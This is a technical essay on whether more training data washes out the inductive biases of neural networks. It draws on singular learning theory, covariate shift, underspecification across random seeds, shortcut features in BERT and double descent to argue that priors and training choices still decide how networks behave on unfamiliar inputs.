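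The data determine the individual weights much less precisely than their product. After a million observations, the product ab is known to within about 0.001, yet there is typically still about a 30% posterior probability that a is larger than 0.1 in size. After a trillion observations, the probability is still about 16%. It goes to zero as the posterior gradually concentrates near the crossing, but only at the rate of 1/log n. If the true value of ab were 0.25 instead, the good settings would lie along two smooth curves, with λ = ½ and m = 1, and even with infinite data the size of a could be anything from 0.25 to 1.

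### The role left to the prior

Any smooth prior that is positive everywhere gives the same λ and m. Switching between such priors changes only the bounded remainder, so in this sense data outweigh the prior in a singular model. But a prior that vanishes at the optimal settings can change the leading terms. In the example, a prior density proportional to |ab| is zero on the whole cross, which raises λ from ½ to 1.

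The prior also determines how the posterior spreads over equivalent settings, however much data there is. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) shows that the free energy equals the average total loss under the posterior plus the divergence of the posterior from the prior. For large n, the average total loss exceeds the total loss at w₀ by only about λ, so almost all of the λ log n term measures how far the data have moved the posterior from the prior. A low λ therefore means the data have changed beliefs about the weights relatively little.

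The bounded remainder can matter at realistic sample sizes, since log n is under 14 even for a million observations. *Programs as Singularities* (2025) warns that lower-order and constant terms may compete with λ log n, and treats the learning coefficient as a starting point for a theory. (If two separate regions of weight space fit equally well but have different learning coefficients, more data will favour the region with the lower one, which can amount to favouring one function over another.)

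### Measurements in trained networks

Mathematicians have calculated or bounded λ for several kinds of model, including networks with one hidden layer, as *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) reports. For larger networks, researchers estimate a local version that describes the region around the trained weights w*. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) gives the usual estimate for transformers, the type of network behind most language models:

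estimated λ = nβ × (average loss over weight settings sampled near w* − loss at w*)

The sampling favours settings that have low loss and are close to w*, and β controls how much the loss counts. If many directions are free, the sampled settings can move far from w* with little increase in loss, so the estimate is low.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, reports that these estimates can reveal differences in effective complexity between models with similar training losses. This is evidence that the loss alone doesn't describe a solution. The accuracy of the estimates is harder to judge. *From Global to Local* (2025) tests sampling methods on models with a formula for the exact answer, but no such formula is available for a language model.

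Ji and colleagues found a serious problem with the standard sampler at larger scale when they studied Pythia-1B, a language model with about a billion weights, at 154 points in its training. Standard settings moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions, so the samples weren't local. When they held the samples close enough to preserve the predictions, the samples showed only the effect of the prior. Other researchers had already published estimates for language models with up to 6.9 billion weights and for a 9-billion-weight model that scores outputs.

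They used their own method, which kept the samples where predictions barely changed, to examine the curvature of the loss for all 144 attention heads and feed-forward blocks, the main components of the model. The number of constrained directions never levelled off. Making the measurement 100 times more sensitive raised the count about 16-fold, because curvature varied continuously from steep to almost flat. So nobody can yet give a definite λ for such a model, and its directions may not divide sharply into constrained and free at any practical amount of data.

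When the task was to close artificial strings of brackets, ranking components by their estimated λ gave a similar order to ranking them by the effect of removing each one, with a rank correlation of 0.64. For brackets in natural text, the correlation was only 0.16. Even an accurately measured λ may therefore be a poor indicator of which parts of a network matter for a particular behaviour.

### Settling on one function

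A defender of the washing-out objection can accept all of this, since equivalent weights give the same outputs. Rügamer states formally that if the posterior concentrates on the set of weights that compute a single function, the variance of the prediction at any fixed input goes to zero, even if the variance of the weights does not.

Several results show that the posterior can converge to a function in this way. Yacoby and colleagues credit Herbert Lee with proving in 2000 that, under mild assumptions, the predictions of an ordinary Bayesian neural network converge to the true function despite its weight symmetries. Nicholas Polson and Veronika Ročková extended this kind of result to deep ReLU networks in 2018, using a spike-and-slab prior, which gives each weight some probability of being exactly zero.

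Liu (2019), in *Variable Selection with Rigorous Uncertainty Quantification using Deep Bayesian Neural Networks*, summarizes how fast the posterior concentrates. For a function of P inputs that can be differentiated β times, the squared error shrinks roughly like

n^(−2β/(2β + P))

apart from a logarithmic factor. With β = 2 and four inputs, halving the squared error takes four times as much data. With a hundred inputs, it takes about 67 million times as much. A guarantee that data eventually determine the function is worth little at such a rate.

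Functions with more structure are easier to learn. Liu proves that if the network can represent the true function, a posterior based on a normal prior concentrates at a rate of about n^(−1/2), again ignoring logarithmic factors. The exponent doesn't depend on the number of input variables. The result requires limits on the size of the weights and the number of nonzero weights, and the network's width must grow more slowly than √n.

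Liu also proves a Bernstein-von Mises theorem for the importance of an input variable, defined as the squared slope of the function with respect to that variable, averaged over the training inputs. Equivalent weight settings give the same function and therefore the same importance, so the posterior for importance can approach a normal distribution even though the posterior for the weights doesn't. After a correction, the 95% posterior intervals contain the true importance about 95% of the time. The correction is needed because noise makes the average squared slope positive even for an irrelevant variable.

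The theorem assumes that the posterior already concentrates on the true function, and Liu measures this by

average of [f(xᵢ) − f₀(xᵢ)]² over the training inputs xᵢ

where f₀ is the true function. On the inputs 0, 1 and 2, this distance is zero between the line y = x and the curve y = x + x(x − 1)(x − 2). But the line's slope is 1 at all three points, and the curve's slopes are 3, 0 and 3. The importance of x is 1 for the line and 6 for the curve. If the training inputs are only ever 0, 1 and 2, no amount of data will show which is right. A guarantee about slopes therefore needs inputs that are spread out enough to determine slopes as well as values, and a network that isn't flexible enough to wiggle between them.

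### Harmless and consequential redundancy

Different weights are harmlessly redundant if they give the same function on every possible input, but not if their functions agree only on the training distribution and differ on other inputs. Both cases can occur in the same small network. In the original setting in the first table, suppose that all the training inputs are positive. The second neuron has an input weight of −1, so it contributes nothing to any training output. The data therefore carry no information about its output weight, v, even though the network's output at x = −1 is v.

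If v has a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1, and the other weights are known, the prediction at x = −1 will still have mean 0 and variance 1 after a trillion positive inputs. By contrast, splitting the first neuron in two leaves the output unchanged at every input. Both kinds of redundancy appear as flat directions in the Fisher information and contribute nothing to λ, so neither measure, calculated on the training distribution, can show whether a flat direction affects predictions on other inputs.

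A different kind of data can reduce the variance of v. A single observation at x = −1 with noise of variance 1 would halve it. But no observation, at a positive or negative input, would help determine how a function that one neuron could compute is split between two.

In Rügamer's setup, redundant weight settings cannot lead to different predictions. The inputs come from a normal distribution that covers the whole input space, so every neuron in the true network is active on some of them, and a function that is correct on the training distribution is correct everywhere. This guarantee rarely holds for large networks. Levine notes that they have an enormous number of weight settings that fit the training examples perfectly but give very different outputs elsewhere. Even a two-layer network with only 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n points in d dimensions.

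More examples from the same distribution will eliminate many of these settings, but not those whose outputs are wrong only on inputs the distribution never produces. Answering the washing-out objection therefore requires functions that agree across the training distribution but differ on inputs the system will receive later, not just weights that are not identifiable.

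## What decides a network's output on inputs unlike its training data?

Inductive bias decides a network's output on inputs unlike its training data, because the data leave that output open. This bias includes the architecture, any penalty on large weights, the network's earlier training, and the random numbers that set its initial weights and the order of its examples. Researchers have measured the effect of those random numbers by training many copies of a network with different ones. The copies can agree closely on ordinary test data and still differ widely on unusual inputs.

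Machine learning researchers call one version of this situation covariate shift. Let p(y | x) be the probability that y is the correct output for input x. Then

training data come from p_train(x) × p(y | x)

later data come from p_test(x) × p(y | x)

The correct output for each input stays the same, but the mix of inputs changes. A blurred photo of a dog is still a photo of a dog, though the training set may contain only sharp photos. If the shift only makes some familiar inputs more common, extra training data still help. Problems arise with inputs that p_train never or almost never produces.

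### Pixels that are always black

A Bayesian neural network averages the predictions of many weight settings that fit the data, but on unfamiliar inputs this average can be less accurate than a single setting. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) investigated such a case in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*. They used a ResNet-20, a standard image classifier, and CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos in ten classes. They sampled the network's posterior by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow method that approximates the exact posterior closely. On ordinary test images, the Bayesian average was over 5% more accurate than the single weight setting with the highest posterior density. On heavily pixelated images, its accuracy was 44%, compared with 69% for the single setting.

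Their explanation is easiest to follow with MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits whose corner pixels are black in every image. A black pixel has the value 0. A neuron in the first layer computes

ReLU(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

If pixel i is black in every training image, the neuron always multiplies wᵢ by zero, so the value of wᵢ makes no difference to the likelihood. The lemma that Izmailov and colleagues prove is this. Suppose that input i is zero in every training example and that the prior treats wᵢ as independent of all the other weights, W′. Then

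P(wᵢ, W′ | data) = P(wᵢ) × P(W′ | data)

The posterior for wᵢ is exactly its prior, as in the earlier derivation for the part of a parameter that doesn't affect the data.

The weight matters if a corner pixel lights up in later use, for instance because of camera noise. Each sampled network then multiplies that pixel by a random draw from the prior. Suppose 100 such pixels have a brightness of 0.5 and the prior standard deviation of each weight is 0.1. Together they add a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.5 to the neuron's input, which can easily change its output.

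Averaging over many networks does not cancel these random amounts, because ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. In a model that is linear in its weights, they would cancel. Suppose the ordinary pixels contribute 0 to a neuron, and the corner pixels add +1 in half the networks and −1 in the other half. The neuron's outputs are then 1 and 0, which average 0.5, whereas without the random amounts the output would be 0.

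Suppose two neighbouring pixels are always equally bright in training. As with Hal's fertilizers, the data then determine only the sum of their weights, but the difference between the weights affects the output when one pixel is brighter than the other. Izmailov and colleagues prove that whenever the training inputs all satisfy some linear equation, a corresponding combination of each first-layer neuron's weights keeps its prior distribution. Pixels that are always black are a special case. In convolutional networks, which apply the same small filter all over an image, the result holds for linear equations that every small patch of the training images satisfies.

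They tested this on MNIST by adding noise along particular directions in the space of images. Noise along the 50 directions in which the training images varied least greatly reduced the Bayesian average's performance but hardly affected the single network's. The two performed about equally well when the noise was along the 50 directions of greatest variation. The results also roughly matched the theory's prediction that Bayesian networks should perform better on rotated or shifted images than on noisy ones, since noise is more likely to break the linear relations between pixels.

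These direct tests used small networks, because even those took hours on eight processors. Izmailov and colleagues expect the analysis to apply to deeper networks such as ResNet-20, which showed a similar pattern of weaknesses.

### Why the single network escapes

The single best-fit network maximizes

log P(data | W) + log P(W)

With a normal prior centred on zero, the second term is a penalty on squared weights. The first term doesn't depend on the weight of an always-black pixel, so only the penalty acts on that weight, and training drives it to zero. If the pixel later lights up, the network ignores it because it multiplies its value by zero. An ensemble that averages separately trained networks is robust for the same reason.

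So the single network does better without having learned anything more about the corner pixels. It is robust because of the penalty, which is part of its inductive bias. Without a penalty, gradient descent would leave the weight at its random initial value, because the gradient is proportional to the pixel's value, which is zero in every training image. A weight of zero is also a good guess only if the pixel is irrelevant. If lit corners marked a new class of image, ignoring them would be a mistake, and nothing in the training data would indicate this.

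Izmailov and colleagues propose a prior that builds in the same guess. For the first layer's weights it is normal, with mean zero and covariance

αΣ + εI

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the training inputs, I is the identity matrix, α sets the overall scale and ε is a small positive number. Along a direction in which the training inputs have variance σ², the prior variance of the weights is ασ² + ε. For an always-black pixel, it is just ε, so every sampled network nearly ignores that pixel.

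The new prior did better than the ordinary one in every case for a fully connected network on MNIST and a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, and it made the Bayesian average competitive with an ensemble of ten networks. The gains were clearest for noisy images and for images from a different collection. The new prior alone did not help much for a convolutional network on MNIST, which needed a further prior that constrained the sum of the weights. On CIFAR-10 images with altered contrast, the Bayesian average still did worse than the single network. Standard priors with heavier tails didn't solve the problem either. The amount and kind of training data did not change, so the improvement came entirely from the prior.

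### The same accuracy from different networks

Ordinary training doesn't sample from a posterior, but it does involve random choices. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues studied the effects of these choices in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). They call a training pipeline underspecified if it can return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. The 2022 journal version defines a pipeline as the full procedure for training and validating a predictor.

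Underspecification differs from a more familiar failure, in which a classifier relies on a misleading feature of its training data. For example, a classifier for skin lesions may rely on surgical ink because doctors had marked the suspicious lesions in the training photos. Ink does predict cancer in those photos, so one would expect every copy of the classifier to rely on it. If the pipeline is underspecified, however, copies trained with the same data and code will differ from one another on new inputs.

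In one experiment, the researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photos, changing only the random seed. In another, they fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger model pretrained on about 300 million images, on ImageNet. Fine-tuning means training an already trained network further, usually on a smaller dataset. The table gives the average accuracy of the copies, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

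| Test images | ResNet-50, 50 copies | BiT, 30 copies |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet (unusual settings) | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The standard deviation of accuracy across ResNet-50 copies was 24 times as large on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. A copy's accuracy on ordinary images was a poor predictor of its accuracy on corrupted ones, so choosing the copy that did best on the standard test wouldn't reliably find a robust one. Copies can also disagree on individual images in ways that average accuracy doesn't show. Among object types found in both datasets, two ResNet-50 copies gave different answers on 24.5% of ImageNet photos and 50.9% of ObjectNet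 photos.

BiT, a larger model pretrained on more data, was more accurate than ResNet-50 on every test. The spread between copies fell on pixelated images but rose on images with altered contrast and on ObjectNet. Part of the increase in spread may be due to ResNet-50's low scores, since copies that are nearly all wrong have little room to differ. The BiT copies also shared their pretraining, so the comparison leaves out any variation that separate pretraining runs would have added.

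D'Amour and colleagues found the same problem in a system that detects diabetic eye disease. The performance of ten copies of the system varied more on images from a camera type absent from the training data than on the standard test set. Two of the copies had almost identical calibration (the match between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies) on the four camera types in the training data, but clearly different calibration on the fifth.

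### A hundred copies of BERT

The differences can be even larger on language tasks. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned Google's language model BERT 100 times on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs where the task is to judge whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. All 100 copies began with the same pretrained weights and differed only in the order of the training examples and the initial weights of the small classifier added on top. On held-out MNLI pairs, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%.

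McCoy and colleagues then tested the copies on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to expose shortcuts. One shortcut is to answer "implies" whenever all the words of the second sentence appear in the first. This gives the wrong answer for "The nurse thanked the pilot" and "The pilot thanked the nurse". Across the copies, accuracy on pairs with subject and object swapped like this ranged from 0% to 66%, where guessing would score 50%. Accuracy on all the pairs where the word-overlap shortcut fails ranged from 5% to 55%.

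According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), Jeevesh Juneja and colleagues later showed that copies that handled word overlap relatively well lie in different basins of the loss from copies that relied on the shortcut. A basin is a region of weight space within which one can move between good solutions without passing through bad ones. McCoy and colleagues had similarly suggested that training has many equally attractive minima and that small accidents determine which one it reaches. They proposed either using stronger inductive biases to choose between the minima or removing the bad minima with training sets that cover more kinds of sentence.

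Some variation between seeds comes from the finite test set rather than from real differences in accuracy. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports on 1,000 fine-tuning runs for each of two sizes of BERT on a paraphrase task. For the smaller model, the error rate had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points on the test set, but an estimated 0.21 over the whole distribution. For the larger model, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so almost all of its variation was real. Results such as those of *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) therefore call for caution. In that study, accuracy on some standard language tasks had a standard deviation of roughly 3.5 points or more across five seeds (a variance of 12 or more). On HANS, the standard deviation for swapped sentences was 17 points, which is much too large to be explained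 by the finite test set.

Variation between seeds also shows only part of a network's inductive bias. On HANS pairs in the passive voice, such as "The pilot was thanked by the nurse" and "The pilot thanked the nurse", none of the 100 copies scored above 4%, so they almost always agreed on the wrong answer.

### How much evidence overcomes an easy feature?

The word-overlap shortcut doesn't fit MNLI perfectly. In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) cite a count showing that 90% of the training pairs with full word overlap had the label "implies". The other 10% were evidence against the shortcut, but many copies of BERT relied on it anyway. Lovering and colleagues set out to measure how much evidence a model needs before it drops an easy feature for the right one.

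They built datasets in which one feature always determines the correct label and a second, misleading feature usually accompanies it. The evidence against the misleading feature is the share of training examples in which it appears without the first. They measured how easily a network can extract a feature by minimum description length, the number of bits needed to transmit the feature's labels using a classifier that learns during transmission. An easy feature needs few bits because the classifier quickly becomes accurate.

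In the simplest experiment, a small network classified sequences of ten numbers, and the misleading feature was whether the sequence contained a 2, which took only about 400 bits. When the correct feature was whether the sequence contained a 1, which took about 300 bits, the network learned to rely on the correct feature alone even if only 0.1% of the 200,000 training examples contained a 2 but no 1. But when the correct feature was whether the first number equalled the last, which took about 398,000 bits, the network still relied on the 2 even if a large share of the examples contained a 2 without the correct feature.

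The researchers then fine-tuned several language models to distinguish grammatical from ungrammatical sentences, using 20 pairs of correct and misleading features. For instance, the correct feature might be whether the verb agrees with its subject, and the misleading one whether the noun just before the verb is singular. The easier the correct feature was to extract relative to the misleading one, the fewer counterexamples the model needed to perform almost perfectly. The rank correlation was −0.82 for BERT and −0.67 for T5, another Google language model.

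In the earlier formula for near-ties, ease of extraction corresponds to the prior odds and counterexamples to the likelihood ratios. Models often stopped relying on the misleading feature once they had seen enough counterexamples, which gives some support to the washing-out objection. However, Lovering and colleagues did not vary ease of extraction independently of everything else in the language models, and they say their results don't establish that it causes the difference.

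The most revealing cases had no counterexamples, so the two features coincided throughout the fine-tuning data and those data could not favour either. In several of these cases, where the correct feature was easier to extract, the models still used it. Their preference must have come from outside the fine-tuning data, most obviously from pretraining. A pretrained network's inductive bias in fine-tuning therefore includes the effects of all the data it saw before. A defender of the objection can reasonably hope that broad pretraining will make good features easy to extract, but a good prior would then be deciding the outcome.

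### Does more varied data bring the seeds together?

More varied data can make networks trained from different seeds behave more alike, but partial variety can also make them differ more. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, trained small language models to turn statements into questions, with 50 seeds for each dataset. Two rules turn "The dog does chase the cats that do run" into "Does the dog chase the cats that do run?" One moves the first auxiliary verb to the front, and the other moves the auxiliary of the main clause. Every question in the training data fitted both rules. The rules differ on "The dog that doesn't bark does run", where the first gives the ungrammatical "Doesn't the dog that bark does run?"

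Every seed reached 100% accuracy on held-out ambiguous questions. Their output on unambiguous questions depended on a second task in the training data, copying statements. All 50 seeds failed to learn the main-clause rule if there were no statements to copy, or if none of the copied statements had a clause in the middle, like "that doesn't bark" above. Most seeds learned the rule if every copied statement had such a clause.

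Copying a statement provides no direct evidence about how to form a question, but a network that has to keep track of interrupted sentences when copying apparently reuses that ability when forming questions. As in Hal's indirect learning, the extra data affected the choice of rule only through the learner's prior, which here is the network's inductive bias.

Mixing the two kinds of copied statement made the outcome less predictable. With 10% of the simpler kind, some runs settled on the main-clause rule and scored 100% on the unambiguous questions, some settled on the first-auxiliary rule and scored 0%, and others kept switching between the two. Qin and colleagues found that runs were more stable when the data contained many different sentence structures. This variety led networks to adopt a general rule, and the share of interrupted sentences influenced which one.

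Larger models and more relevant data can also make success more reliable. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits, using hundreds of random seeds. At many network sizes, the seeds fell into two clusters, one that mostly succeeded on the longer numbers and one that mostly failed. As the networks grew, the successful cluster came to include most of the seeds. Networks with one layer never succeeded on the longer numbers, however wide they were, even though they added numbers of the trained lengths perfectly.

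Zhao and colleagues also reset the last layers of Qwen2.5, a pretrained language model, with 80 different seeds and retrained it on a mixture of news and multiple-choice questions. When multiple-choice questions made up 5% of the mixture, most copies of the half-billion-weight version scored near zero on a multiple-choice test. At 10%, some learned the format and others didn't, and above 20% they all did. The 1.5-billion-weight version learned the format reliably at 10%. This is evidence that data and scale can remove variation between seeds. But the test questions were of the same kind as those in the mixture, so the result mostly concerns how quickly networks learn from evidence they receive.

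The largest study of pretraining seeds gives a less encouraging result. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) pretrained 278 small language models on statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. Cities appeared only as arbitrary codes, so a model could learn the map only from these statements. They then fine-tuned each model to give the angle between two lines, each joining two cities. Each fine-tuning example used four cities from the Americas or four from the rest of the world, while the test examples combined cities from both groups.

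The final pretraining losses of all 278 models were within 5% of each other, and the median accuracy on held-out questions of the trained kind was 89%. On questions that combined the two groups, accuracy ranged from 7% to 50%, and only 15 models reached 30%. Pretraining loss poorly predicted which models did. Changing the seed for fine-tuning usually mattered much less than changing the seed for pretraining.

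Yang and Park trace the difference to the models' internal representations of the cities. They took two poor models and trained their internal activations to match those of a good one, using only ordinary pretraining text. After fine-tuning, the two models scored 28% and 27% on the combined questions. When they instead trained the poor models to match the good model's outputs on the same text, the outputs became more alike on the training distribution, but the scores on the combined questions stayed at about 7%.

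In another version, no pretraining statement related a city in the Americas to a city elsewhere. The models learned two separate maps, and the data hardly constrained how the maps fitted together. None of 30 fine-tuning runs scored above 20% on the combined questions. Training the models further on statements that linked the two groups, before fine-tuning them on angles, still did not produce a joint map that supported answers to those questions. So the order in which evidence arrives can affect what a network learns, whereas a Bayesian whose observations are independent given each hypothesis reaches the same posterior in any order.

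### Evidence that models converge

Most of these experiments use small models or tasks designed to produce different results from different seeds. Language models are more consistent across seeds under ordinary conditions. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained Pythia language models from nine new seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. Training went much the same way at every seed, apart from a few outliers. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) includes three seeds of a model with 3 billion weights, which averaged 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 on standard tests. Scores on a grammar test varied more, by 1.6 points.

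*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) measured the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the next-word predictions of Pythia models that differed only in random seed, throughout training. The predictions first became very similar, because the models had all learned little besides how common each word is. They then diverged sharply as the models began to use context, even though every model was getting more accurate. After about 2,000 steps, the larger models slowly converged again, at a rate that increased with model size. The smallest models ended up about as far apart as they had started.

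The convergence was also uneven. Predictions from different seeds became more similar for common words and for words like "the" and "of", but for rare words they were further apart at the end of training than at the beginning. This makes sense if agreement depends on the amount of relevant evidence, since a model sees few examples of a rare word.

These results support the washing-out objection, but the test text was of the same kind as the training text. Blackwell and Dubins's theorem gives reason to expect agreement on such text, at least for Bayesians, but not elsewhere. Yang and Park tested ten Pythia seeds at each of two sizes on a task that goes beyond the training examples. They fine-tuned the models on facts about invented people, such as which city someone lives in and which country that city is in. They then asked which country a person lives in, using people whose two facts the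 models had never had to combine. Accuracy ranged from 21% to 32% for the models with 160 million weights, and from 30% to 54% for those with 410 million. The larger models did better on the whole but differed more from each other, even though Fehlauer and colleagues had found that larger Pythia models agree more on ordinary text.

Some researchers think that networks converge in their internal representations as well as their predictions. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a 2024 hypothesis by Minyoung Huh and colleagues that representations become more alike as networks grow, even between image and text networks, and that the networks are approaching a shared statistical model of reality. If so, large networks might also come to agree about inputs that none of them has seen.

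The evidence for part of this hypothesis is fairly strong. Networks tend to agree about which items are most similar to a given item, and according to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), this finding has held up under closer examination. But the paper disputes the conclusion that networks converge only in such local relationships, because earlier comparisons of local and global similarity also changed what was being compared. Networks that agree about which items are similar can still give different answers. For example, two networks could both represent a blurred dog as close to a sharp dog and to a blurred wolf, but one could classify it as a dog and the other as a wolf.

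Convergence between networks could also come from a shared inductive bias. Two Bayesians with the same prior agree about everything after seeing the same data, including questions the data don't bear on. Copies of a network that differ only in their seed share an architecture, a training method and a dataset, so their agreement can't show which of these produced it. When Qin and colleagues left interrupted sentences out of the training data, the networks trained from all 50 seeds failed to learn the main-clause rule, although that rule fitted every training question. Agreement between image networks and text networks is better evidence that the data are responsible, since those networks have less in common.

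## Does more data weaken the inductive bias of gradient descent?

More data weakens the inductive bias of gradient descent only when the new examples add new constraints on the weights. If a network grows along with its dataset, the share of weight space that the data leaves undetermined may not shrink.

### What takes the place of the prior

Gradient descent does not apply Bayes' rule and has no explicit prior. Linear regression shows what takes the prior's place. Let X be a matrix with one training input in each row, y the list of correct outputs and w the weights, so that Xw is the list of predictions. To reduce the squared error, gradient descent repeatedly changes the weights by

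−η Xᵀ(Xw − y)

where η is the step size and Xw − y is the list of errors. This change is always a weighted sum of the training inputs, so gradient descent never moves the weights in a direction at right angles to all of them. If the step size is small enough, training that starts from w₀ ends at

w₀ + X⁺(y − Xw₀)

The pseudoinverse X⁺ maps the initial errors to the smallest weight change that best corrects them. Gradient descent therefore ends at the best-fitting weights closest to its starting point, and the components of the weights orthogonal to every input keep their starting values.

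Suppose the only training example has input (1, 1) and correct output 2. Any two weights that add up to 2 fit it. Starting from (0, 0), the prediction is too low by 2, and the smallest correction adds 1 to each weight, which gives (1, 1). Starting from (3, 0), the prediction is too high by 1, and the smallest correction takes ½ off each weight, which gives (2.5, −0.5). On the input (1, 0), the first model predicts 1 and the second predicts 2.5. A million more copies of the training example would change neither prediction because, as with Hal's two fertilizers, the data determine only the sum.

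The match with Bayesian inference can even be exact here. Suppose the data have no noise and the starting weights come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The weights at the end of training then have the same distribution as the Bayesian posterior with that normal distribution as the prior, so each training run gives one draw from the posterior. In the example, the sum is exactly 2 under both, and the difference has mean 0 and variance 2.

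Weight decay, a penalty on squared weights, eventually removes the dependence on the starting point. As with the always-black pixels, the data don't constrain the difference between the weights, so only the penalty acts on it, shrinking it to zero. With n copies of the example and a penalty of λ/2 times the sum of the squared weights, each weight ends at 2n/(2n + λ). This approaches 1 as n grows, so the penalty's effect on the sum vanishes, but at every n the penalty alone makes the two weights equal. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.01, the difference takes about 700 steps to halve, so much of it remains after a short run.

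The length of training matters even without a penalty. Suppose gradient descent minimizes the average error over the examples, and the inputs vary along some direction, independently of the others, with a mean square of s. Each step of size η then multiplies the remaining error in that direction by 1 − ηs. With η = 0.1 and s = 1, the error is practically gone after 100 steps. With s = 0.000001, about 99.9% of it is left after 10,000 steps. With enough steps, the data would determine the solution in that direction too, but training usually stops first.

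Finally, the outcome depends on how the model turns weights into functions. In the earlier cubic polynomial example, the training inputs are 0, 1 and 2, and the correct outputs are 0, 1 and 2. If the weights are the coefficients of 1, x, x² and x³, gradient descent from zero finds a curve that fits perfectly and predicts about 2.14 at x = 3. If the same polynomials are instead written as combinations of 1, x, x² and x(x − 1)(x − 2), the last term is zero at every training input, so its weight stays at zero and the prediction at x = 3 is 3. The two models can express the same functions, so starting from zero is not a neutral choice. *The Relativity of Induction* (2020) lists the sources of a deep network's inductive bias as its architecture, starting weights, optimizer, training procedure, early stopping, regularization and loss function.

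### How many directions the data fix

In a linear model with d weights, n examples fix n directions in weight space and leave d − n free, as long as n is smaller than d and no example's input is a linear combination of the others. Whether more data helps then depends on how d changes as n grows.

| Examples | Free directions if d is always 1,000 | Free directions if d is always 10n |
|---|---|---|
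| 10 | 990 (99%) | 90 (90%) |
| 100 | 900 (90%) | 900 (90%) |
| 500 | 500 (50%) | 4,500 (90%) |
| 1,000 | 0 | 9,000 (90%) |

The washing-out objection works best in the middle column. In the last column, 90% of the directions stay unconstrained by the data, however large n is.

Counting examples can mislead in both directions. A large dataset can leave some weights free, because real examples are often not generic. MNIST has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels each, but they don't determine the weight of a corner pixel that is black in every image. A small dataset can also be enough for good predictions, because a free direction in weight space affects a prediction only if the new input points partly along it. If most of the variation in the inputs lies in a few directions, a modest dataset can determine the weights along those directions, and the model can then predict well on similar inputs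 even though the data leaves most of weight space undetermined.

### Double descent

The best-known evidence that inductive bias matters in large models is double descent. As a model gets more parameters, its error on new data first falls, then rises to a peak near the interpolation threshold, where the model can just fit the training data perfectly, and then falls again. Classical statistics predicts the first fall and the rise, as the model starts to fit noise, but not the second fall.

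In *Bayesian Double Descent*, Polson and Sokolov (2025) took 20 noisy observations of sin(5x) and fitted polynomials of degree 1 to 50 with the pseudoinverse, which gives the same fit as gradient descent started from zero. Degree 1 was too simple, and degree 5 followed the curve well. Around degree 20, the polynomial passed through every point but swung wildly between them. At degree 50, it still passed through every point and predicted new data better than at degree 20.

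At the threshold, only one setting of the coefficients fits, so we must accept it even if its values are extreme. Beyond the threshold, infinitely many settings fit, and the pseudoinverse returns the one with the smallest sum of squares. This smallest sum cannot rise as the model grows, because any degree-30 fit is also a degree-50 fit with the last 20 coefficients set to zero. By this one measure, the larger model's solution is at least as simple.

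The same pattern can appear in neural networks, either as the model grows or as training goes on. *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024) shows it for ResNet-18 image classifiers trained for up to 4,000 passes through CIFAR-10, with 15% of the training images deliberately mislabelled.

As a dataset grows, test error can fall, rise and then fall again, a pattern called double descent. *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019) holds the number of weights fixed and varies the number of examples. Suppose a linear model has 1,000 weights, the inputs are independent standard normal variables, the squares of the true weights add up to 1, and the noise has variance 0.25. If gradient descent starts from zero, the model's expected squared error against the noiseless outputs is 0.93 after 100 examples and 0.75 after 500. It then rises to 2.4 after 900 and is much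 higher near 1,000, before dropping to 0.25 after 2,000. Without noise, there would be no peak.

### The dispute over "Inductive biases stick around"

In *Inductive biases stick around*, Hubinger uses double descent to reject the objection that more data washes out inductive biases. He points out that every model past the interpolation threshold fits the training data perfectly, and concludes that all further improvement comes from the implicit prior. If modern machine learning is mostly in this regime, he says, techniques will matter for how well they find the simplest model that fits the data. He adds that if gradient descent is biased roughly toward simplicity, larger models that fit the data perfectly must be simpler than smaller ones that do.

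He explains this in Bayesian terms, using a hypothetical training process that considers an ever larger set of hypotheses and always picks the one with the highest posterior probability. At first, a larger set brings in hypotheses with a higher likelihood. Once some hypothesis fits the data perfectly, noise included, the likelihood can't go any higher, so enlarging the set can improve the choice only by adding hypotheses with a higher prior probability.

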